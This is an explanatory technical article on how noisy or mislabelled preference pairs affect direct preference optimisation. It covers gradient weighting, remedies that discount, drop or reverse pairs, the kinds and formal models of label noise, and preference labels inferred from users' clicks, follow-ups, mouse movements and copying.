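# Reweighting noisy preference pairs in preference optimisation

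## Preference pairs and the loss they train

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons between responses. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then usually on examples of good answers, and finally on judgements about which of two answers is better. This last stage uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, with a label marking one response as chosen and the other as rejected. In an example from *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), one response names Canberra as the capital of Australia and the other names Sydney, so the label should mark the Canberra response as chosen.

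Comparisons are popular because they are easy to collect. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. One dataset in its experiments holds 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two responses and a record of which one a person preferred.

Labels are sometimes wrong. In a flipped pair, the label points to the worse response, which is Sydney in this example. In a tie, neither response is better, so any label is arbitrary. Zhu and colleagues write that preference data is "rarely clean", and the flip rate, the share of pairs with a flipped label, is usually unknown. Developers also infer many labels from users' behaviour or a model's scores instead of collecting them from raters.

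### From rewards to probabilities

Learning from labels takes a theory of how they arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind (chess ratings rest on the same formula). It gives each response a number r, its reward, and makes the rater's choice depend only on the difference between two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

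The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. So a label that favours the response with the lower reward isn't necessarily a mistake. Under the model, when the difference is 1, about 27 labels in 100 will do so even if every rater is careful.

### The DPO loss

When direct preference optimisation (DPO) appeared in 2023, the established method had two stages. Developers first fitted a reward model, a separate network that scores responses, so that its scores made the observed labels as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model. Then they applied reinforcement learning: the language model wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. This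 works, but it requires training extra networks and generating text throughout the second stage. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes this method side by side with DPO.

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the penalised objective has an exact solution, which gives the best model's probabilities in terms of the rewards and the starting model's probabilities. Solving that formula for the reward of a response gives an expression in the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels in the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The language model can therefore serve as the reward model, and ordinary training on a fixed set of pairs replaces reinforcement learning.

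The score that DPO assigns to a response is its implicit reward:

implicit reward = β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the reference model)

The reference model is a frozen copy of the starting model. The number β (beta) is a setting that the developer picks. The margin m of a pair is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

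loss = −log σ(m)

Suppose training has made the Canberra answer ten times as probable as it was under the reference model, and the Sydney answer a tenth as probable. With β at 0.1, the implicit rewards are +0.23 and −0.23, the margin is 0.46, and the implied probability that a rater prefers Canberra is 0.61. Implicit rewards measure change from the reference model, so a response can be more probable than the other and still have the lower implicit reward, if training has made it less probable than it was.

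With a larger β, a smaller change in the model's probabilities produces the same margin, so the model stays closer to the reference. At a β of 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, a margin of 3 requires the log-ratio to change by 30. A change that large is plausible because the log-probability of a response is a sum over all its word fragments, and a few hundred small shifts add up. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) used a β of 0.01 for its language model, and at that value the same margin requires a change of 300. Margins from studies with different β values are therefore not directly comparable.

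### Why a wrong label pulls harder as training succeeds

Training proceeds in small steps that lower the loss, and the slope of a pair's loss decides how much that pair contributes to a step. The slope of σ(m) is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), so

d/dm [−log σ(m)] = −(1 − σ(m)) = −σ(−m)

Each step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a strength proportional to the gradient coefficient σ(−m), where m is the pair's margin. At the start of training, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so every margin is zero and every coefficient is one half, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) explains. The coefficient falls as the margin grows.

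When the labels are correct, this coefficient helps because pairs the model already orders correctly count for less, and training focuses on those it still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that the coefficient also matters in practice. When they raised the probability of chosen responses and lowered that of rejected ones without it, the model answered requests for summaries by repeating the word "when".

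If the model learns from the rest of the data that factually correct answers are better, the margin of a correctly labelled pair rises, while that of a pair with a flipped label falls below zero because the model now ranks the two answers in the opposite order to the label.

| Size of the margin | Pull of a correctly labelled pair (positive margin) | Pull of a flipped pair (negative margin) | Ratio |
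|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.953 | 20 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 148 |

A flipped pair at a margin of −3 has a gradient weight of 0.953, about twenty times the 0.047 of a correctly labelled pair at +3. This ratio is e raised to the size of the margin, so it grows as the model gets better at telling good responses from bad.

As margins grow, flipped pairs therefore gain influence even though the flip rate stays fixed. If one label in ten is flipped, the flipped pairs supply a tenth of the total pull at the start, but 69% once every margin has reached a size of 3. The two sides balance at a margin of about 2.2, which is the logarithm of 0.9/0.1. In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) derive the general rule that DPO in effect estimates how probable a label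 is, and that its ideal margin is the logarithm of the odds of the observed label, errors included. Random flips at a rate below one half therefore preserve the order of two responses, but limit how strongly the model can learn to prefer the better one.

That calculation assumes that the margins of all pairs change together, which doesn't happen in real data. A large model can also memorise a flipped pair. The pair's margin then becomes positive and its gradient shrinks towards zero, but only because the model has learned the wrong preference.

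A harder problem is that the coefficient doesn't distinguish flipped pairs from correctly labelled pairs that the model has not yet learned. Either kind can have a margin of −3 and receive a coefficient of 0.953, which is appropriate only if the label is correct. *ROPO* (2024) calls DPO's weighting "aggressive" because it gives more weight to pairs with negative margins, even though a negative margin can be a sign that the label is doubtful.

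### Keep, discount, drop or reverse

The remedies at issue here change how much each pair counts. A weight is a number that multiplies a pair's loss, so that training minimises the average of weight times loss, as Qu and colleagues write it. The pull of the pair shrinks in proportion. (Papers on DPO often call the gradient coefficient a weight as well. The coefficient is part of the plain DPO loss, and a weight in the sense used here comes on top of it.)

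A developer who suspects that a pair is mislabelled can keep it at full weight, discount it with a weight between 0 and 1, drop it with a weight of 0, or reverse it by swapping the preferred and rejected responses. For a pair with a margin of −3, these options have the following effects.

| Treatment | Loss for the pair | Pull at a margin of −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | −log σ(m) | 0.953 towards the label |
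| Discount (weight 0.5) | −0.5 × log σ(m) | 0.476 towards the label |
| Drop | 0 | none |
| Reverse | −log σ(−m) | 0.047 against the label |

Mildly down-weighting a flipped pair does little here. At half weight, it still contributes ten times as much to the gradient as a correctly labelled pair with a margin of +3. The two contribute equally when the flipped pair's weight is 0.05.

The case for reversal is that anyone who knows a label is wrong also knows which response is better. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) object to filtering because it discards this information. In the table, though, almost all the immediate benefit at a margin of −3 comes from removing the wrong pull of 0.953, and the corrected label adds only 0.047. Reversal adds more near a margin of zero, where it pulls with strength one half, but there the margin gives hardly any evidence that the label is wrong. Reversal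 is also the riskiest choice, because reversing a correctly labelled pair trains the model to prefer the worse response, while dropping the pair only loses a training example. For a tie, reversal replaces one arbitrary label with another.

Luo and colleagues put all four treatments (keeping, discounting, dropping and reversing a pair) on a single scale by assigning each pair a reliability, the probability that its label matches the true preference. A reliability of 1 gives plain DPO, and values between one half and 1 discount the pair. At one half, the label carries no information and the pair drops out. Below one half, the pair trains the model towards the opposite preference, and at 0 the label is fully reversed. Reliability is easy to confuse with an ordinary weight on the loss, which drops a pair at 0 rather than reversing it.

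### Win rate, and what it depends on

Researchers mostly measure success by win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's response to that of a named comparison model. A win rate of 50% means the two models are level. The judge may be a person, a general-purpose language model instructed to compare the two responses, or a reward model that scores both.

The choice of judge can change which method wins a comparison. Rafailov and colleagues compared summaries from DPO with summaries from a model trained by reinforcement learning. When they asked GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, which summary better covered the important points, DPO won 47% of the time. When the instructions also asked for concision, DPO won 54%, and human judges preferred it 58% of the time. GPT-4 tended to choose longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. The gap between judges was wider when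 Cho and colleagues tested their noise-robust method against plain DPO on Vicuna, a set of 80 prompts. Their method won 76.9% of the time when judged by Skywork, an open reward model, but 61.3% when judged by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The comparison model matters as much. DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time against summaries written by people, but this is little evidence of how they would fare against another trained model. For work on noisy labels, the most informative comparison is with DPO trained on the same data with uncorrupted labels. Luo and colleagues made this comparison using 19,852 pairs. They flipped a share of the labels at random, trained a small language model with plain DPO, and had the Skywork reward model judge its responses to 2,000 prompts. Against the model trained on uncorrupted labels, it won 45.9% of the time with 10% of labels flipped, 41.7% with 20%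 and 34.5% with 30%.

Reweighting is meant to recover the performance lost to noisy labels. How much it can recover depends on where the labels come from when no person provided them, and on how weights can separate bad labels from good ones when a flipped pair and a merely difficult pair may have the same margin. It also depends on how much finding the bad labels helps, once the choice of judge and comparison model is taken into account.

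## What makes a preference pair noisy

Researchers call a preference pair noisy for at least five reasons, and a method that helps with one can do harm when the noise has another cause.

| Kind of noise | Example | Treatment that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | A rater who knows that Canberra is the capital clicks on the Sydney answer | Reverse if the evidence is strong, otherwise drop |
| Forced tie | Two correct answers differ only in word order, and the form requires a choice | Drop |
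| Weak preference | One of two good summaries reads slightly better | Discount |
| Systematic bias | A rater picks a confident wrong date over a hesitant correct one | Reverse if a fact-check exposes the error, otherwise discount pairs that fit the bias |
| Real disagreement | One person wants a detailed answer and another wants two sentences | Keep or discount, depending on whom the model should serve |

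A slip is the clearest case for reversal, since one response is better and the rater would agree on a second look. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization*, object that standard losses give a misclick the same weight as a deliberate judgement. Yet even an obviously odd label can be hard to classify. One prompt in a training set they inspected asks for the topic of a short text about a film, given as a single number from 1 to 14. Both responses open with the correct number, 13. The rejected response then adds a sentence of explanation, while the chosen one goes on to make up more texts and label their topics, some of them wrongly. The cause could be a slip, which would affect only this pair, or a taste for long responses, which would affect labels throughout the data.

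Raters who compare texts usually can't declare a tie (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*). The MultiPref dataset is an exception. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of its 10,461 pairs and could call the responses equal. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), 26% of the annotations left after filtering by length were ties. If raters had been required to choose, those annotations would have become arbitrary labels.

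A method can drop the comparison between two responses and still train on their text. *DPL* (Nath, Volozin and colleagues, 2025) drops the comparison when both responses are equally good and trains the model to imitate the chosen one. When both are equally poor, it only lowers the probability of the rejected one.

When a preference is weak, the label is correct but doesn't show how weak the preference is. If 60% of people prefer one response, the ideal margin is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. But many datasets have only one label per pair, so the observed share is 100%. As Nath and colleagues explain, the model can then keep lowering its loss by widening the margin between the two responses without limit. Giving such pairs less weight in the loss slows this widening.

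Systematic bias is the hardest kind of noise to treat because its errors reinforce each other. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) classifies the causes of annotator disagreement and separates random from systematic variation because a model can learn only the systematic kind. When raters favour long responses, a model trained on their labels learns that length is good. Its margins on the biased pairs turn positive, so those pairs start to look clean.

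Language models used as judges have their own biases. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) had three of them compare MultiPref responses in both orders. Swapping the order reversed the verdict on 24% to 45% of pairs, depending on the judge. This test can reveal position bias, but not a bias towards confident wording.

### Formal models of noise

To simulate noisy labels, or to prove that a method tolerates them, researchers need a rule for how errors arise. The simplest rule is equal random flips, under which every label has the same probability η (eta) of being wrong. This rule describes misclicks well but is a poor model of most other noise. *Robust Preference Optimization with Provable Noise Tolerance for LLMs* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the first version of ROPO, uses it and assumes that η is below one half.

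An annotator may also err more often in one direction. Suppose that every pair has a first and a second response in a fixed order. The model of unequal flips then has two rates:

ε₁ = probability that the label favours the second response when the first is better

ε₂ = probability that the label favours the first response when the second is better

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, argue that unequal flips are equivalent to equal flips at a mixed rate. If π is the share of pairs in which the first response is better, that rate is

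η = π × ε₁ + (1 − π) × ε₂

In their example, the first response is better in 80% of pairs. The annotator labels all of those correctly and mislabels half of the rest, so the overall error rate η is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

An example with 100 pairs shows why this works. If 10 labels are wrong, all among the 20 pairs in which the second response is better, the error rate is 50% for those pairs and 0% for the rest. Swapping the two responses in a random half of all the pairs, and flipping the labels to match, makes the rates equal. On average, 50 pairs then have the better response first and 50 have it second, with 5 wrong labels in each group, so both error rates are 10%. The swap doesn't change the loss, which depends only on the margin. DPO ignores the order anyway, since it stores each pair as a chosen and a rejected response. Nishimori and colleagues conclude that loss functions designed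 for equal flip rates can handle unequal ones too.

The swap evens out the average rates, but all 10 wrong labels still belong to the same 20 pairs. If something in the text distinguishes those pairs, such as the style of one model, the trained model can still learn the bias.

The result also requires both rates to be below one half. Nishimori and colleagues motivate their work with an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's output to GPT-3.5's, regardless of quality. This annotator is wrong about every pair in which GPT-3.5 did better, so one of the two rates is 1 and their result does not apply. Such labels carry no information about which GPT-4 responses were actually better, so no loss function can recover that information from them.

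In the most general model, the flip probability depends on the prompt and both responses. A bias towards length fits here, with a flip more likely when the worse response is much longer. The "uncertain" model is a special case in which only the closeness of the two rewards matters. Gao and colleagues simulate it under the name of stochastic noise:

flip probability = σ(−Δ / γ)

Here Δ is the reward of the better response minus that of the worse one, and γ (gamma) is a temperature that sets how unpredictable the annotator is. When Δ is 0, the annotator is forced to choose between tied responses, so the flip probability is one half. The probability falls as Δ grows.

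Gao and colleagues intend the stochastic rule to imitate unpredictable people. They also simulate a reward model that has learned people's preferences imperfectly, by adding a normally distributed error to each reward and picking the response with the higher total. Pairs with similar rewards again flip most often. If each error has a standard deviation of 1, a pair with a Δ of 1 flips about 24% of the time.

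### When a surprising label is not an error

At a temperature of 1, the uncertain model is the Bradley-Terry model, in which even careful raters sometimes prefer the response with the lower reward. Gao and colleagues count each of these preferences as a noisy label.

Their settings give an idea of how common such labels are. On pairs of summaries, a temperature of 0.9 made 20% of labels noisy, and 1.25 made 25% noisy. On dialogues, 0.75 gave 25% and 1.06 gave 30%. So at a temperature of 1, annotators who followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly would have a "noise rate" of between 20% and 30% without making any mistakes. This is only a rough illustration because the rewards come from a trained reward model, and the result depends on their scale.

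The true label of a preference pair can be hard to determine. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) quotes a prompt that asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response, the model introduces itself as a robust and scalable server. In the other, it prints the database's command prompt and waits for input. Both responses reflect reasonable readings of the request.

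Suppose that 60 out of 100 people prefer the response that plays along. The other 40 gave flipped labels if the true label is the one that favours the higher reward. But if a label is a sample of what people want, all 100 labels are correct, and the ideal margin of 0.41 represents the split. Reversing the 40 labels would turn a mild preference into a certainty, because no finite margin would be large enough to fit 100 identical labels.

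Labelling mistakes are hard to distinguish from real disagreement. If 60% of raters prefer one response but all raters misclick 10% of the time, that response would receive 58% of the labels. A group that made no mistakes but was divided 58 to 42 would produce the same labels. Telling the two cases apart requires further evidence, such as a second judgement from the same raters or their error rate on questions with known answers.

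### Disagreement between people

Jha found that the two experts assigned to a pair in the MultiPref data disagreed 50.1% of the time, counting a tie as a possible verdict. On the 2,885 pairs where the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers, the two groups still gave different verdicts on 23.6% and named opposite winners on 9.2%. On a smaller set from MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversations, the benchmark's creators and outside experts gave different verdicts on 30.5% of pairs and named opposite winners on 8.5%. Much of the apparent conflict is therefore one side calling a tie where the other has a preference.

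Across all the MultiPref pairs, Jha found that experts and crowdworkers disagreed on 48% of those from closely matched models and 51% of those from the most unequal ones. If closeness in quality caused most of the disagreement, the second figure should be lower than the first. This result counts somewhat against the uncertain model, but not decisively, because a weak model can write a good response to an easy prompt.

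Zhang and colleagues found opposing preferences in 39% of MultiPref pairs, even after setting aside pairs on which every annotator had at most a slight preference. The share was 24% in HelpSteer2, a dataset in which three to five people rated each response. Annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

The researchers then sorted samples of these pairs by cause, allowing several causes for each. Length was a cause in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and a vague prompt was a cause in 20% and 22%. In one case, a person asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators could prefer either the 356-word answer or the 53-word answer without making a mistake.

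Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than annotator error. They have good evidence that taste is important, but it can't show that slips such as misclicks are rare. Their "errors" category, at 14% and 24%, covers faults in the responses that annotators missed or judged differently. It doesn't include misclicks, and a misclick on the necklace pair would probably have counted as a disagreement about length.

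DPO treats pairs that divide annotators in the same way as unanimous ones, which Huang, Zong and colleagues criticise in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. One response is to classify the disputed pairs as noise, as *α-DPO* does when it groups pairs that reflect an individual's preference with mislabelled ones.

One objection to reweighting is that it erases minority preferences. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) gives the example of whether social media platforms need stricter regulation. One response supports regulation to combat misinformation, and the other opposes it to protect free speech. Training on average feedback already favours the larger group, and reweighting can make this worse. If the groups split 70 to 30, plain DPO has an ideal margin of 0.85. Giving the minority's labels half weight raises the margin to 1.54,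 and dropping them leaves it with no upper limit.

Cao and colleagues reply that an algorithm that seeks "a single, unified preference model" can only treat structured disagreement as noise. They assume that a collective preference exists behind the labels and that each annotator reports it with some reliability. Their reply is partly convincing, because a model that has no information about its users can't give each group the answer it prefers. And where the question has a factual answer, there is little reason to train the model to follow a minority that prefers Sydney.

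Even a single model could respond to contested questions by reproducing the split in opinion, asking what the user wants or presenting both sides. A collective preference that always matches the majority rules these options out. Estimating reliability from agreement also carries a practical risk. Cao and colleagues estimated a reliability for each of MultiPref's 227 annotators and found that most scored high, while a minority, whom they describe as noisy, scored much lower. A careful annotator with unusual tastes could score as low as a careless one, and would then lose influence on factual questions as well.

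### One label for several qualities

A single person can also have conflicting views of one pair. In *Learning from Noisy Preferences*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue this about image generators, which developers also train with a form of DPO. An image may have better composition but worse texture than the other, or be beautiful but fail to match the prompt. The annotator still records one overall winner, and training then favours everything about that image, including its flaws.

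The chosen image has the better texture in some pairs and the worse texture in others, so training moves the model towards better texture on some pairs and away from it on others. Liu, Li and colleagues prove that combining several qualities into one label produces such conflicting updates. Their method, Semi-DPO, keeps the labels of pairs without an apparent conflict and replaces the other labels with the model's own predictions.

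*Learning from Noisy Preferences* used five reward models, which score qualities such as visual appeal and fit to the prompt, to find the pairs without a conflict. According to its project page, all five agreed with the human label on only 176,999 of 851,293 pairs, or about 21%. The other 79% of labels are not necessarily wrong, because a unanimous vote is a strict test. Five independent models that each agreed with the human label 73% of the time would all agree with it on about 21% of pairs, though the real models are not independent.

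A preference label isn't false just because the preferred image is better in some qualities and worse in others. If the annotator cared more about composition than texture, and the developer wants the model to make the same trade-off, the pair is useful evidence. The label is coarse because it combines several qualities into one judgement, but reversing it would only reward a different set of flaws. Labelling each quality separately would help more than reversing the label. MultiPref does this for text, with separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness.

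### Where the figure of 20% to 40% comes from

Researchers often justify noise-robust training by stating that 20% to 40% of preference pairs are noisy. Cao and colleagues, for example, take this figure from Gao and colleagues, who compiled it from several kinds of earlier studies.

| Source of the preference | Reported "noise" | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 19–37% on MT-Bench | How often human judges disagreed |
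| Language models acting as judges | 15–34% on MT-Bench, 22% on summaries, about 41% on Meta's data | How often the judge disagreed with people |
| Reward models | 21–27% on summaries, 35% on WebGPT, 36–37% on Meta's data | How often the reward model failed to predict the human label |

Liang and colleagues found a similar range in the same way. They compared human annotators, two language models and the existing labels on a set of summaries, and found 57% to 76% agreement. They interpreted this as a noise level of roughly 25% to 45%.

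These figures measure disagreement, which is not the same as the flip rate. Suppose that every pair has a true label and that two annotators each get it wrong with probability e, independently of one another. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

disagreement = 2e(1 − e)

A disagreement rate of 20% then corresponds to an error rate of 11%, and a disagreement rate of 40% to one of 28%. So the usual range would overstate how many labels are wrong even if taste played no part. Ties, weak preferences and differences of taste lower the estimated error rate further.

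Shared bias has the opposite effect, because two annotators who are both misled by confident wording will agree on the wrong response, and their mistake won't add to the disagreement rate. The 20% to 40% figure is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of flipped pairs. Treating expert labels as correct doesn't solve the problem either, because the experts in MultiPref often disagreed with each other.

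Ties should be counted separately from wrong labels. UltraFeedback is a popular training set whose labels come from the scores GPT-4 gave each response. Nath and colleagues report that the two responses scored about equally in roughly 17% of pairs. Some of these may be weak preferences that a ten-point scale is too coarse to register. Even if every other label were correct, about one pair in six would still have a label that gives almost no information about which response is better.

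## Labels inferred from what users do

Explicit labels are hard to collect because someone has to ask for each one, and few users volunteer them. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users press buttons such as thumbs-up or thumbs-down. But chatbot users leave many other traces, such as clicks, copied text, complaints and mouse movements. A developer can turn these into implicit preference labels by adopting a rule about what each trace means.

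| What the user does | Rule for making a pair | Error the rule invites |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks one of several suggestions | The clicked suggestion beats one that the user passed over | The user clicked it because of its position |
| Asks for a change | A rewrite that follows the request beats the original | The user was moving on to something new, or the rewrite is worse |
| Reads further or longer in one of two responses | The response that held more attention wins | The response was longer, or its place on the screen affected how people read it |
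| Copies a response | The copied response beats an uncopied one | The uncopied response was just as good, but the user had no reason to copy it |

### Clicks on suggested questions

Cici, a chatbot from ByteDance, suggests three questions the user could ask next. The obvious way to label these questions is to mark the one the user clicks as chosen and the other two as rejected. But Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *From Clicks to Preference* that users click the first suggestion more often because of its position. A model trained on these labels partly learns which kind of question tends to come first.

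Their fix is to discard clicks on the first suggestion and, for each remaining click, to treat an earlier suggestion as the rejected one. A user who clicks the third suggestion has passed over two in better positions, so the bias towards early positions can't explain the choice.

The fix works less well for ties. Suppose that the three suggestions are equally good and that, out of 100 clicks, 50 fall on the first, 30 on the second and 20 on the third. The obvious rule produces 200 pairs, of which 130 favour the earlier suggestion. The fix keeps only the 50 clicks on the second and third suggestions, and reverses the bias, because every pair it produces favours the later suggestion. The first suggestion can appear in this data only as a rejected response, so if the model tends to put the most natural question first, a reward model may learn to score natural questions lower.

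Yin and colleagues also allow for clicks that are simply unpredictable. Their reward model gives each suggestion a mean score μ and a spread s instead of a single number. The probability that a user prefers A to B is then roughly

σ((μ_A − μ_B) / k), where k = √(1 + (π/8)(s_A² + s_B²))

A large spread shrinks the difference between the means, which weakens the pull of a surprising click. If a click contradicts a mean difference of 3, its pull is 0.95 in an ordinary reward model, 0.68 when both spreads are 1, and 0.26 when both are 3. The spread therefore acts much like a weight that discounts uncertain pairs. It doesn't correct position bias, though, because a consistent bias looks like a clear preference.

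The researchers built 950,000 pairs from seven weeks of clicks. Their reward models picked the clicked suggestion in 67% to 70% of test pairs from the same source, but in only 56% to 60% when a retrained model had written the suggestions. These figures don't show how much of the error comes from random clicks and how much from the reward models.

In a seven-day test on live users, fine-tuning on click data raised the click-through rate by 25% over a version that relied on prompting alone. Reinforcement learning with the new reward model and several other rewards brought the gain to 34%. Clicks are a weak test of a system trained on clicks, since users may click on a tempting suggestion that isn't useful. In a more convincing test, annotators counted the useful suggestions in 100 conversations, out of a possible 300. The final version produced 80 more than the baseline, compared with 44 more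 without the click-based reward model.

### Follow-up messages

A user who is unhappy with a response may ask for a change. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, looked for such requests in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. They used the language model GPT-4o to classify users' messages. Re-attempts with feedback, in which the user refines the request or comments on the response, made up 26.51% of all messages. New requests made up 40.40% and praise only 1.25%. After the fifth turn of a conversation, feedback accounted for 83.15% of messages.

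Their method, reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), turns each re-attempt with feedback into a preference pair. The language model rewrites its earlier response to take account of the message. The rewrite becomes the chosen response and the original becomes the rejected one. DPO then trains on these pairs, together with a short summary of each user's preferences. (A second version of RLHI has a reward model rank several responses, which makes its labels a product of model scores.)

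Users don't compare the two responses, so the label assumes that the user disliked the original and that the rewrite is better. The first assumption is safe when a user who wanted a 2,000-word essay complains, "i said 2000 + word". Jin and colleagues also count it as feedback when a user receives 20 themes for a summer camp and asks for 20 more creative ones. The assumption is doubtful in that case because the user may have liked the first 20.

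In another of their examples, a user asks what it means to wear a hood in a fictional world, then asks how different social classes there see it. The second question builds on the first answer. A rewrite of the first answer that covered social classes would answer a question the user had not yet asked, and DPO would penalise the original for leaving them out.

Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026) note in *UPSHIFT* that a follow-up may reflect a change of topic or progress on a task rather than a preference. They therefore measure how the model's internal state changes between the first response and a later one, and average this change over all of a user's conversations. A change that recurs is more likely to reflect a lasting preference. The averaging should remove one-off changes of topic, but not a habit such as always asking for more examples after a good answer.

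For RLHI, Jin and colleagues avoided training on ChatGPT's outputs by keeping only the users' messages and having a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write new responses. A complaint about ChatGPT's answer was therefore counted against a different answer, which may not have had the same fault.

The researchers filtered the data heavily, keeping only English conversations from users who had 3 to 100 of them and gave meaningful feedback. They then scored both responses in each pair with a reward model and dropped any rewrite that scored lower than its original. They also dropped pairs if the original was short or scored very badly, or if the two scores were far apart, because these can be signs of an unclear prompt.

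With the filters on pairs, RLHI gained 23.4 points on a test based on real users' conversations and 17.7 on standard benchmarks, compared with only 2.5 and 3.3 without them. The final labels therefore depend heavily on the reward model as well as on the users.

A comparison with rewrites that ignored the feedback shows how much the users' messages contributed. OpenAI's o3 model judged whether a given user would prefer a response over ChatGPT's original answer.

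| Training | Win rate against ChatGPT, real users' conversations | Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Rewrites without the feedback | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Rewrites guided by the feedback | 52.0% | 35.2% |

The model gained 19.5 points on users' conversations, about 14 of them without being shown what the users had said. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, the feedback made almost no difference, which fits the idea that follow-ups mostly carry information about a particular user or conversation.

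Jin and colleagues also tested feedback that was correct by design. They took 10,000 wrong mathematics solutions whose faulty steps human annotators had already marked, and simulated users who pointed out the first mistake. Training on the rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. This supports the rewriting step, but real users' messages are rarely so reliable.

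### Mouse movements and gaze

Reading behaviour is available even when the user neither clicks nor complains. Chang and colleagues asked crowdworkers to question chatbots about topics from Wikipedia, and recorded their mouse position and, through their webcams, their gaze about ten times a second. The dataset covers 59 workers and includes 695 comparisons in which a worker saw two responses side by side and stated which was better.

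The researchers used these explicit labels to train a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, instead of inventing a rule themselves. The forest predicts the worker's preference from features such as reading time and the furthest point reached in each response. The idea is that people spend longer on a response they like and read more of it.

But attention also depends on how the page is laid out. The workers read the left response faster than the right one. Their mouse movements matched their eye movements closely on long responses, which they had to scroll through, but only weakly on short ones. A response may also take a long time to read because it is confusing. A rule that rewards attention can therefore favour responses that are long, poorly written or in a certain position on the screen.

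The random forest matched the worker's label on 64% of pairs, while models given only the text did so on about 55%. The 64% is probably too high because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful features using all of the data, including the test pairs. With every feature included, accuracy was 61%.

The researchers then trained eight small language models on the predicted labels, using a noise-robust version of DPO. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini gave scores from 1 to 10 to responses from the models with and without this training.

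| Source of the labels | Agreement with workers | Average gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' explicit labels | – | 0.11 |
| Text only | 55% | 0.12 |
| Gaze, without mouse | 61% | 0.11 |
| Mouse, without gaze | 63% | 0.35 |
| Mouse and gaze | 64% | 0.19 |

The mouse data clearly helped, but more accurate labels didn't always produce better models. Adding gaze data made the predictions slightly more accurate but the trained models worse, which Chang and colleagues attribute to noise in the gaze data. Explicit labels came without a measure of confidence, so the researchers used ordinary DPO for them. The comparison therefore changes both the source of the label and the loss, and the low gain from explicit labels doesn't show that mouse movements reveal preferences better than workers can state them.

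Explicit labels had their own order bias. When workers saw one response at a time and compared it with the previous one, 70% of their labels favoured the current response.

### Copying, and what its absence means

People copy text that they want to use elsewhere, so copying is good evidence that a response was useful. Not copying is much weaker evidence that a response was bad, because people who are chatting rarely copy anything, however good the conversation is, while someone who asks for a definition may copy it into a document. A rule that treats every uncopied response as bad will penalise types of response that people rarely copy. This is a form of selection bias, because the chance of seeing positive feedback depends on the type of response.

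Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, address this with a method called ImplicitRM. It trains a reward model on single responses, and the resulting scores could then label pairs. The method assumes that a user copies a response only if two things are true: the response is satisfactory, and the user is inclined to act. If p is the probability of satisfaction and a is the probability of acting, then

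P(copied) = p × a

Each response belongs to one of four groups, and users copy responses from only one of them. The shares of the other three groups among uncopied responses depend on how often satisfied users copy.

| Satisfied? | Inclined to act? | Copies? | Share of uncopied responses when a = 0.2 | Share when a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Yes | No | No | 0.65 | 0.19 |
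| No | Yes | No | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| No | No | No | 0.28 | 0.08 |

The second row comes from Bayes' theorem:

w = P(satisfied, given no copy) = p(1 − a) / (1 − p × a)

With a at 0.2, this is 0.56/0.86, or 0.65. With a at 0.9, it is 0.07/0.37, or 0.19. The fact that a user didn't copy a reply is therefore weak evidence against a conversational reply but strong evidence against a definition.

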